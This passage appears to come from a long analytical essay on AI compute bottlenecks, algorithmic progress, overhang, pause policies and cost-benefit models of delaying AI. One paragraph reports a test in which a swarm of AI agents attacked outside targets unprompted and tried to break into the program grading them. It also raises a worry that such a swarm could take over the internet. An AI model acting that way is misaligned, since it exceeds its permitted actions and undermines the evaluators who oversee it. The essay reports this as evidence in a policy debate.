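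The most conspicuous shortage in 2026 is of memory. Without high-bandwidth memory close beside it, an AI processor sits idle waiting for data. The 2024 study had already identified this memory, along with the packaging that joins it to the processor, as the main limit on chip production. SK Hynix, Nvidia's main supplier at the time of that study, now expects demand to exceed supply through 2030 because the most advanced manufacturing is difficult and new plants take a long time to build (TechRadar, *RAM 'demand exceeding supply to persist through 2030' warns SK Hynix*, 2026). Samsung also expects the shortage to last for years (Wang, *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*, 2026).

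These companies have an interest in predicting strong demand. SK Hynix has just reported its highest quarterly revenue ever, $78.3 billion (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). A shortage means only that buyers want more than they can get at current prices, and production can still be growing.

Part of the growth in high-bandwidth memory output so far has come from switching silicon wafers over from ordinary computer memory, which can't continue indefinitely. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (2026) puts high-bandwidth memory's share of production at 20% in 2026, nearly 30% in 2027 and perhaps almost 40% by 2029. Doubling the share over three years adds only about 26% a year. The rest of the growth has to come from new factories and from fitting more memory on each wafer. Manufacturers also have a reason to build cautiously,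 since the boom could end in overcapacity, as Howell warns in *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (2026).

### The stock of human text

Estimates of the remaining training text vary more than those for any other input, and forecasters have already moved the date when they expect it to run out. *Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos et al., 2022) predicted that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026. By 2024, it was clear that carefully filtered web pages could work almost as well as books and that developers could train on the same text more than once. The revised paper estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens and predicted that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032.

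Epoch's 2030 study estimated that the indexed web holds 500 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 3,000 trillion. The largest known training sets had about 15 trillion. Training a model 30 times larger on 30 times more text takes about 900 times the compute, or 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, developers would reach that amount in late 2029, shortly before the 2030 target.

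Much of that text is low quality, however. The filtering for FineWeb, a collection of web pages, removed about 85% of the original tokens. The same filter would leave 75 trillion of the 500 trillion. According to the Muennighoff team's formula for repeated data, training on these four times would be about as useful as training on 280 trillion new tokens, and would support a run of about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That brings the date forward by about a year, to the end of 2028. This may be too early, because a growing share of compute goes to reinforcement learning, which needs little new text.

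Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, reported that companies already seemed to be running into trouble, although their models used only about 15 trillion of an estimated 300 trillion tokens of text. If a shortage of text was the cause, the usable part must have been far smaller than 300 trillion tokens. OpenAI's pretraining loss later fell, so the shortage he described did not end progress in pretraining.

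Images and video could roughly double the stock of training data. Epoch estimated that the internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, and that each image or second is worth around 22 tokens, which adds some 400 trillion tokens. It is uncertain whether training on video would improve a model's reasoning.

Developers who run short of data can also use models to generate more text, which takes compute. Epoch reasoned that a model that uses ten times more compute to produce its output can write as well as one trained with ten times more compute. Generating a training set would then take about as much compute as training on it, so the total compute needed would double. If compute grows fourfold a year, that doubling sets a developer back by six months. Epoch called this very speculative, since nobody had yet shown that it works for frontier pretraining.

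### Investment and revenue

Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion over the year. Microsoft cut its own plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, which suggests that its spending was limited at the margin by supply rather than money.

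These companies used to pay for such investments out of their earnings. In June, Epoch AI (2026) compared the cash generated by the four companies and Oracle with their spending on equipment. Cash was growing about 23% a year and spending about 70%. At those rates, spending would overtake cash around the third quarter of 2026.

That forecast appears to have been correct. Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more cash than they generated in that quarter, whereas a year earlier they had $36.4 billion left over, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays figures from the Financial Times. Microsoft's surplus of $18.6 billion was too small to offset this. Epoch's trend implied that spending would overtake cash generated in early 2027 at Google and in the third quarter of that year at Meta, so both ran short sooner than expected,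 although one quarter may be unusual. Both companies still report profits, because they pay for equipment at once but deduct its cost over several years. But further growth in spending now depends more on lenders and shareholders.

Some people in the industry think capital is already the tightest limit. The Information introduced a panel of cloud executives by saying that capital, not compute, was becoming the primary bottleneck. It cited an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that one gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion, and a projection that meeting demand in 2030 could take nearly $7 trillion of investment.

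Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that money is unlikely to limit AI compute in the near term. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Lenders have since provided or committed nearly $50 billion for the programme. Broadcom, which profits from selling the chips, guarantees most of the debt for them, and Google partly guarantees the rent on the data centres. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on the largest guaranteed part of the debt but wanted 8.5% on the part without a guarantee, which also ranked behind the rest for repayment.

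This is good evidence that lenders will finance an AI company well beyond its current revenue if a richer company shares the risk. It is weaker evidence that they will finance the next tenfold increase, because Broadcom and Google cannot guarantee unlimited amounts. If AI revenue fell short, the guarantors would also have to pay out just as their own sales fell. Anthropic's revenue had risen to an annual rate of more than $47 billion by May 2026, so its lenders have not yet faced such a shortfall.

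Shareholders have become more nervous since then. *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that shares in Alphabet, Google's owner, lost nearly $500 billion in value after its October results, although its cloud sales had more than doubled. AI answers were bringing in less advertising money than ordinary searches, but Alphabet kept its spending plans. *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (LaC News24, 2026) reports a Bank of America estimate that spending by the large data-centre companies could reach $1,163 billion in 2027. If that covers the same four companies, it is about 60% more than in 2026, so growth would be slower but still very fast.

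Growth at such rates cannot last for many years. Epoch puts investment in AI infrastructure at 1.4% of American GDP in early 2026, twice its earlier share. If that investment kept growing 70% a year while nominal GDP grew 5%, it would reach 10% of GDP in 2030. Investors would supply that much money only if AI produced enough revenue to repay them, and better models do not guarantee such revenue. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, AI progress could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically by 2030.

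### Longer lead times

In 2025, Epoch AI also argued that the growth of compute would slow well before anyone ran out of money. Investors don't know what a much larger model will earn, so they prefer to increase their investment in steps and see the results of each step before paying for the next. As the sums grow, each step takes longer because the developer needs things that take longer to build.

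| Developer's investment in compute | What it has to arrange | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | about 6 months |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade of a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

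Epoch concluded that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, which was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Epoch's lead times move the date to around 2035. The delay is longer than two years, even though reaching a trillion from $15 billion takes not quite two tenfold increases, because Epoch lets the delays accumulate as the stock grows.

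The estimate assumes that investors wait to see revenue, but they might instead trust test results or early sales. Builders can also work much faster than usual, as xAI did when it completed its Colossus data centre in 122 days. Epoch concedes that the effect could be half as large as it estimated. It also expected developers to sustain fivefold growth in training compute for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips.

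Investors have so far been less patient than the argument assumes. OpenAI's spending on compute has been growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, both faster than the forecast's 2.2-fold. At threefold growth, OpenAI's compute spending would reach a trillion dollars in 2029. The Next Web (2026) reports that Wall Street's consensus forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. But the argument about physical construction looks stronger than it did, because a memory shortage that lasts until 2030 is what one would expect when demand grows faster than anyone can build factories.

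### What forecasters expect

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, also from 2025, finds that current trends in compute, investment, data and energy could all continue to 2030. According to the report, the most credible reasons for a slowdown are a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy. The lead-time essay gives a more pessimistic forecast of what developers will do, which is compatible with Epoch's finding that the trends could continue.

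*Slowdown After 2028* predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, at about the time natural text runs out. If fivefold annual growth slows by that much on a logarithmic scale, compute will grow 1.5-fold to 1.7-fold a year, close to the rate at which Genewein's team expects compute per dollar to improve. Spending would then have stopped growing, and compute would grow only because chips improved. Progress equal to that of the six years after ChatGPT's release would take 20 to 25 years. Genewein's team thinks progress may continue without major obstacles until the end of the decade, but that current methods may just as well reach their natural limits by then.

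Even some people who expect very rapid progress expect the growth in inputs to end. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the largest AI cluster would need one gigawatt of power in 2026, ten in 2028 and a hundred in 2030, when it would cost more than a trillion dollars. He thought such growth could not continue far into the 2030s, so he considered this decade the most likely time for human-level AI to arrive. His figure for 2026 was about right. If the power capacity of the largest single site keeps doubling every ten months, it will reach ten gigawatts in 2029 and a hundred in 2032.

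Critics who doubt the method itself have a worse record on timing. The psychologist Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, still held in September 2026 that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. His claim is harder to test because models could improve for years and never reach that level.

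Many researchers agree with LeCun. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people for its 2025 report on the future of AI research, and 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence. Respondents could believe this and still expect large gains from scaling, because general intelligence is a very ambitious goal, but people often cite the result as a forecast of a plateau. It is also unclear what counts as a current approach, since reasoning models had only just appeared and some respondents may have seen them as a departure from scaling.

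The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel a more precise question in April and May 2026. To count as general AI, a system had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If it does arrive by then, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) in 2047. The institute thinks recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

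A survey can show that specialists disagree and that few are certain, which is useful to know before planning around any one date. But their expertise doesn't necessarily extend to memory chip factories or bond markets, and their answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. Although an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks, the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

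## Models of a slowdown: what would continue if compute stopped growing

If compute stopped growing, AI models could still improve as researchers found better training methods. How much they could improve depends on how quickly methods have been advancing, and on whether researchers can keep finding better ones without ever more compute for experiments.

### How fast training methods improve

The standard estimate of how fast algorithms improve comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which compared hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 chips to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,100 in 2024.

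More recent estimates vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the yearly reduction at 16-fold to 60-fold for 2023 to 2025. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports a range of 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10, and calls its method "quite unreliable". At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates 1.6-fold when model size and the amount of data stay the same.

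The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The threefold figure covers only pretraining. MIRI's figure also includes later training stages, and it tracks the least compute any developer has used to match or beat a given score. Matching a score is easier than setting a record, because a later developer can train on a stronger model's output. MIRI's rate is therefore weak evidence of how fast the best model would improve if compute stopped growing.

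### A forecast driven by compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what slower growth in compute would do to METR's time horizons. They start with two equations:

Y = F(A·C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Y is a model's time horizon at 50% success, C is its training compute and A is the efficiency of the methods. In the first equation, doubling A has the same effect as doubling C. In the second, E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, λ sets how much adding experiments helps, and β sets how much harder it gets to find new ideas as methods improve.

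If E grows at a steady rate, A soon does too, at λ/β times that rate. The team also assumes that training and experiments keep the same shares of total compute. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons and OpenAI's compute both grew at roughly constant rates. Put together, these assumptions give a simple rule:

future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

If compute grows half as fast on a logarithmic scale, time horizons double every 14 months instead of every seven.

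The boldest assumption is that only experiments limit the search for better methods. The second equation leaves out both human and AI researchers, so AI systems in the model cannot speed up progress by doing research. When the team adds human researchers in an appendix, halving the growth of compute slows horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, which hardly changes the forecast. Adding AI researchers would change it more, but the team did not do this.

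Models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families were trained in nearly the same way as others in their family, so comparing them tests the link between compute and time horizon. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within families, or 95% after a correction for how much data each model saw. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the compute gives a time horizon about 2.8 times as long. The largest models fell slightly below the line, which may be a sign of diminishing returns.

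The projection of future compute uses OpenAI's spending forecasts up to 2030, as reported by The Information, and extends the 2029–2030 growth rate after that. It assumes that compute per dollar keeps improving as it has since 2018. On this path, compute grows at nearly its old rate until about 2028 and then more slowly.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years, or 7 with diminishing returns |
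| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |

Harder milestones suffer longer delays because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow years after 2028.

These dates now look too late. If time horizons double every four months from the 16 hours that METR gave for Claude Mythos Preview, they will reach a month of work, about 170 hours, around the middle of 2027, two years earlier than the forecast that assumed no slowdown. The acceleration is also a problem for the theory, which ties capability growth to compute growth by a fixed ratio. METR found that Anthropic's training compute had not sped up enough to explain the company's faster progress.

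### If compute stopped altogether

Whitfill and colleagues studied a slowdown, but their equations also apply to a complete stop. Suppose methods have been improving 3.5-fold a year, the rate they derive from their data, and β is 1. If compute for experiments then stops growing, efficiency rises by a fixed amount each year instead of multiplying by a fixed factor. The table shows how much longer time horizons would become.

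| What keeps growing | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute and experiments | 11 times | 380 times |
| Experiments only | 3.1 times | 17 times |
| Neither | 1.8 times | 2.5 times |

A halt to larger training runs would thus slow progress a great deal, but a developer that could still expand its experiments would make far more progress than one that could not. The value of β is a guess, but values from 0.5 to 2 give a bottom right figure of 3.6 to 1.8, which is still less than 1% of 380.

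### Do better methods need larger models?

The middle row of the table assumes that a better method is equally useful at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues give reasons to doubt this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained small transformers alongside LSTMs, the older type of network that transformers replaced. The transformer's advantage grew with scale: the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

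The team then extrapolated to about 10²² FLOP, the scale of notable models in 2023. At that scale, methods had become about 3,360 times more efficient since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. In logarithmic terms, 88% of that gain came from the switch to transformers and Hoffmann's correction to the balance between model size and data, two changes whose benefits depend on scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain may have been only about 20-fold.

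Part of what looked like a steady stream of inventions may therefore have been one old invention yielding larger gains each year as developers bought more chips. Those gains would stop growing as soon as compute did. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had looked for the same effect in published results and found it negligible. Gundlach and colleagues have the advantage of running controlled experiments, but their largest model had 29 million parameters, so the figure of 3,360 depends on a very long extrapolation. They also left out reinforcement learning and everything else invented after 2023.

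*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme version of this dependence, in which capability equals training compute (T) multiplied by the smaller of A and T. If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 leaves capability at 100 unless T also rises.

But the same economists point out that researchers may have favoured methods suited to large models because compute kept growing. Under a lasting limit, they would have a strong reason to look for methods that work well in small training runs, as many university groups already do. We can't tell from the historical record how much they would find, because the leading developers have never had to look for such methods.

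### Do researchers need more compute to find them?

Testing a new idea can take little compute even if its full benefit requires scale. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the total compute used in the paper that introduced each one. Either a limit equal to GPT-2's training compute or a limit of eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half of them. A quarter needed almost no compute, typically because they were faster ways to do the same calculation.

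The inventors of the transformer, which is on Barnett's list, used one machine with eight chips and about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a millionth of the compute in a large training run today. A compute limit might not have prevented the discovery, but it would have kept anyone from seeing its value. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) draws a more optimistic lesson from DeepSeek-V3, which came close to the frontier although its developer had limited hardware.

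Barnett's totals omit failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and the secret work of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The compute used in such papers has also been growing 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP, so limits that would have done little in the past could become more restrictive. But researchers with less compute would presumably waste less of it.

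Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied whether developers can replace experiments with more or better thinking. They used data on how four AI companies divided their budgets between staff and compute as compute became cheaper to estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two. The elasticity is above 1 if one input can easily replace the other, and 0 if extra amounts of either are useless without more of the other.

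Their first estimate was 2.58, which suggests that researchers could make up for missing chips. They then measured research compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, since each experiment needs more compute as models grow. This time the estimate was about zero, so extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The data are not enough to determine which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, that final training runs took 10% of research and development compute and experiments took the rest. The two figures may be based on different definitions of research and training, but if the true ratio changed over the years, both elasticities could be wrong.

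### Could AI research sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition under which AI-assisted research would keep accelerating capability even on frozen compute. They multiply three quantities:

r × u × s > 1

The first, r, is how fast methods improve relative to how fast research effort grows. The efficiency of methods and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1. The second, u, is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on Epoch's capabilities index. The third, s, is the number of points gained each time methods become 2.7 times more efficient, which is about 6.5. The product of the three exceeds 1 only if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%.

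The estimate of u is only a rough guess. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that a recent model made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. The true value is probably lower, because people tend to overestimate such gains. With these numbers, the product is about 0.6, so progress on frozen compute would still fade, though AI assistance would make it fade more slowly.

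But the conclusion is sensitive to the first number. One estimate they list is that methods improve tenfold a year when all training stages are counted. If research effort still only tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to 7%, below the 9% estimate. Research effort has probably grown faster recently too, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had risen 100-fold in six months.

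Two of the economists are similarly cautious in a note published by METR (2026). They find no overwhelming evidence for any particular bottleneck and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The AI-assisted speed-up that METR later found at Anthropic doesn't settle the matter either, because the company's compute was growing throughout.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment that gives some direct evidence of a bottleneck. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress largely levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human experts kept producing improvements for longer. The experiment covered one narrow task, and newer agents may keep making progress for longer.

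### Overhang

The most common technical objection to a pause is that developers could make up for lost time in one jump once it ends. Suppose the largest feasible training run would grow fivefold a year without a pause, and developers pause large runs for two years while chip factories and data centres keep expanding as before. When the pause ends, a developer could start a run 5 × 5 = 25 times as large as the last one.

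Cunningham and colleagues use a slope of 6.5 points, which implies that 25 times the compute adds about 21 points to Epoch's index, more than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. If methods also improved threefold a year and nobody used them on large models, they would multiply effective compute by a further 9, for a total increase of 225 times.

If chip building stopped as well, the 25-fold jump would mostly disappear. A developer could still enlarge a run by diverting chips from serving customers, but it could have done that before the pause too. Stopping only the development of better chips would reduce the jump much less. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that compute per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year, or 1.7-fold in two years, so most of the jump comes from building and buying more chips. The jump also depends on the largest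 runs continuing to outgrow the chip supply. If they grew only as fast as the world's total AI computing capacity, about 3.3-fold a year by an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the jump would be about 11-fold.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a jump happens only if the limit ends suddenly or developers find a way around it, and only if they can then catch up with where they would have been. It is doubtful that they could catch up, because a developer learns from each generation of models how to train the next. A training run of 10²⁸ FLOP goes better for a team that completed one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. Better models also bring in revenue, investors, staff and useful data, all of which a pause would reduce. With less revenue expected, fewer people would pay for the chips.

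The first condition depends on politics. A limit could expire on a fixed date, a court could strike it down, or a government alarmed by a rival's progress could abandon it. A planned end can be more gradual. In the example, regulators could let the permitted size rise 25-fold a year, and developers would catch up with the fivefold trend after two years. If regulators spread the catch-up over four years, the limit would rise about 11-fold a year, which is still faster than the original growth but leaves time to test each generation before the next.

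In *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, the campaign group PauseAI quotes the researcher Nora Belrose, who warned that ten years of better hardware would make AI systems at least 16 times faster and that lifting a pause all at once could cause a rapid takeoff. PauseAI calls this a serious concern and wants the pause to cover relevant hardware improvements too. It would not lift the pause until developers know how to build safe AI.

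A pause that covered hardware would shrink the overhang. The promise to wait for safety is less convincing, because the objection is mainly about pauses that end earlier than intended. Developers who caught up after a pause would at most be about where they would have been without it, but with less experience of the intermediate models. AI Impacts considers time most valuable close to the dangerous level, when safety researchers have the most relevant models to study. Two years of delay followed by a jump might therefore be worth less than two years spread over a slower advance.

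### What each kind of limit would slow

A government or a group of developers could limit the size of single training runs, each developer's total compute, or the capability of models. The table applies the overhang example's assumptions to each limit.

| Limit on | What would still improve | Largest jump if lifted after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Single training runs | Permitted models, through better methods and longer reasoning | 25-fold in compute |
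| Total compute, with chip building stopped | Permitted models, but more slowly because experiments are frozen too | Little or none in compute |
| Capability | The cost and speed of models at the permitted level | 225-fold in effective compute |

A compute limit on single training runs would leave most research unaffected if experiments really take 90% of research and development compute. Developers would use better methods as they found them, so capability would keep rising during the limit and jump less when it ended. The limit would have to count reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, or developers would move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

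The limit on training compute would also have to come down over time. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold to 60-fold a year. If a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train now, 10²⁵ would be enough after about two years at the low rate or seven months at the high rate. MIRI's catch-up rate is the relevant one here because the worry is that someone will reproduce a known capability with less compute.

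A limit on total compute would slow progress the most, because larger models, experiments and everyday use would all compete for the same chips. Barnett distinguishes a budget of operations per month from a limit on the hardware a developer may own. A budget would do little to stop improvements that need many chips for only a few minutes, but a hardware limit would block some of them. Neither would stop researchers from testing ideas that need only a handful of chips. Customers would lose access to compute along with researchers.

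A capability limit targets the danger most directly, and it would apply however a developer reached the forbidden level. But PauseAI, which would restrict models expected to exceed GPT-4, concedes that such a limit is tricky to enforce because capabilities are hard to predict before training. Chips and methods would also keep improving while models stayed under the limit, so it could create the largest overhang of the three.

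The order of these limits is more reliable than the multiples. Fivefold growth in training runs and threefold progress in methods are past trends, and a serious pause would probably disrupt both by cutting investment. The jumps also assume that developers could use all their new compute well on the first attempt. For a long halt, the most important question is how much progress in methods would continue under a freeze on experiments, and no one has measured this directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could measure it by randomly varying the staff and compute they give research teams, though they admit this would be expensive.

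## Arguments about whether a halt would be good

Many objections to a pause are objections to pausing alone while a rival carries on. But even if a halt bound every developer in every country, and nobody lost a lead or ran a secret programme, people who agree that AI is dangerous would still disagree about whether they wanted it, because it would also delay whatever good the next models would do.

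### What the time could be used for

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about the automation of AI research. They warned that capabilities could accelerate until no one can understand or control the resulting systems, and that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight. They asked the US government to help develop the tools for slowing down, but did not ask it to use them yet.

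Much of the hope that a halt would do good rests on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes an incident that shows how much work remains. During a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to break into the program that was grading them. Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. With more time, researchers could look for the cause in the training process, test remedies and build better monitoring. Amodei also wants the public to have time to decide how society should use AI, since developers may release several generations of models in the years it can take to pass a law.

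All of these benefits would depend on what companies and legislators did during the halt. Companies would have to keep paying for safety research while they had no stronger model to sell, and legislators would have to pass laws.

### A break-even test

The main cost of a halt is the delay to medicine and economic growth. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and mentions that his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A simple formula can weigh such losses against a reduction in risk. A delay pays if

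(1 − p₁)(1 − dT) > 1 − p₀

Here p₀ is the probability of a catastrophe without the delay, p₁ is the probability with it, T is the delay's length in years, and d is the share of the future's value lost per year of delay. Suppose that two years of safety work would cut the risk from 10% to 7%. If d is 1%, the left side is 0.93 × 0.98 = 0.911, which is more than 0.90, so the delay is worthwhile. If d is 2%, the left side is 0.93 × 0.96 = 0.893, so it isn't. The break-even value of d is about 1.6%.

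People who agree about the danger can therefore still disagree about the pause. Suppose someone cares only about people alive today and thinks that advanced AI would stop them from dying of disease and old age. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the world's deaths at 170,000 a day. That is 62 million a year, or just under 0.8% of the population, which is low enough to make the two-year pause worthwhile on this view. The pause would not be worthwhile for someone old or ill enough to have a 5% chance of dying each year.

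For someone who also cares about all future generations, a two-year delay is tiny compared with the thousands or millions of years that people might still live, so other dangers matter more than the delay. In *Pause For Thought*, his 2023 review of a debate about pausing, the blogger Scott Alexander puts the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%. He also thinks that without AI, there is a more than 50% chance that humanity will be dead or in steep decline within a century. Spread evenly, 50% over a century is about 0.7% a year. Alexander expects these non-AI dangers to take generations to become acute, so the annual risk in the first few years of a halt would be lower than 0.7%.

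A halt would not stop medical research either. PauseAI would exempt narrow systems, such as those for medical diagnosis, and doctors could keep using existing general models. New drugs also have to pass clinical trials. If trials are the main bottleneck, researchers could spend the halt testing treatments that current AI has helped them find, and a year without better models would delay cures by less than a year. This reply is weaker for more ambitious goals, such as reversing ageing, which may require much stronger models.

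The formula treats a catastrophe as the loss of everything, although some disasters would kill only part of humanity and others might leave people alive in misery. It fixes the length of the delay in advance, but a government could shorten or extend a pause as evidence came in. It also does not account for who would be harmed by the delay. Above all, p₁ is a guess, because nobody has measured how much two years of safety work reduces the risk. If an overhang caused a sudden jump in capabilities when the pause ended, p₁ could even be higher than p₀, and the pause would then be worse than no pause even if the delay itself did no harm.

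### How much risk is growth worth?

The economist Charles Jones examined the trade-off between growth and extinction in more detail. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that a journal published in 2024, supposes that AI raises economic growth to a rate g but carries a yearly risk δ of killing everyone. It is worth running the AI for longer as long as

δ · v ≤ g

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts consumption per person at about $40,000, so v is about 6. He sets g at 10%. With a risk of 1% a year, using AI for another year costs the equivalent of 6% of consumption and gains 10%, so society should continue. With a risk of 2%, the cost is 12% and society should stop at once. Jones says that both risk figures are "completely made up", and they lead to opposite decisions.

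The value of life rises as people get richer, so at some point even a 1% annual risk of extinction stops being worthwhile. When this happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and society should use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer while accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling, and society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%.

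Jones then calculates the highest risk worth taking if the risk comes all at once, when society adopts the technology. In the last column, AI makes consumption unlimited immediately.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When γ is 2, unlimited wealth would justify a risk of only 7% because, with Jones's numbers, a person's wellbeing today is already 6 on a scale with a ceiling of 7. Even infinite riches could raise it by only a sixth, and ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually close much of that gap anyway.

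Longer life affects the acceptable risk far more than growth does. If AI also cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which in this model doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk would rise from 4.9% to 29%. This is because extra years keep adding to total wellbeing, while wellbeing in any one year has a ceiling. The case against delay thus depends much more on medicine than on growth, at least for people whose needs are already largely met. Jones points out that poorer people gain more from extra consumption and would accept larger risks to get it.

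Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With unlimited consumption and γ at 2, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't improve health. If AI halves the death rate, it raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because all later generations would live longer too.

Jones compares adopting AI with never adopting it, so his figures do not directly show whether to pause. He notes that it may be best to wait until safety work cannot reduce the risk further, and only then make the comparison. On that reading, the table shows how low the risk should be before a halt ends. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added the option of pausing to Jones's model. He later found that a programming error had kept his code from finding the best overall choice. The corrected code favours a pause under some assumptions.

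Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, since each person's risk is the same either way. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, because extinction would leave nobody to rebuild or have children. On that view, the acceptable risk is lower than the figures in the table.

### How long should people wait?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom asks when it would be best to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. He considers only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. A launch with probability x of killing everyone would then raise life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, x would have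 to be below 33%.

This compares launching at once with never launching. To find the best date, Bostrom assumes that the initial risk p₀ falls at a steady rate r as safety work advances. The yearly death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. If the launch happens after t years, people alive today can expect to live

(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) · (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

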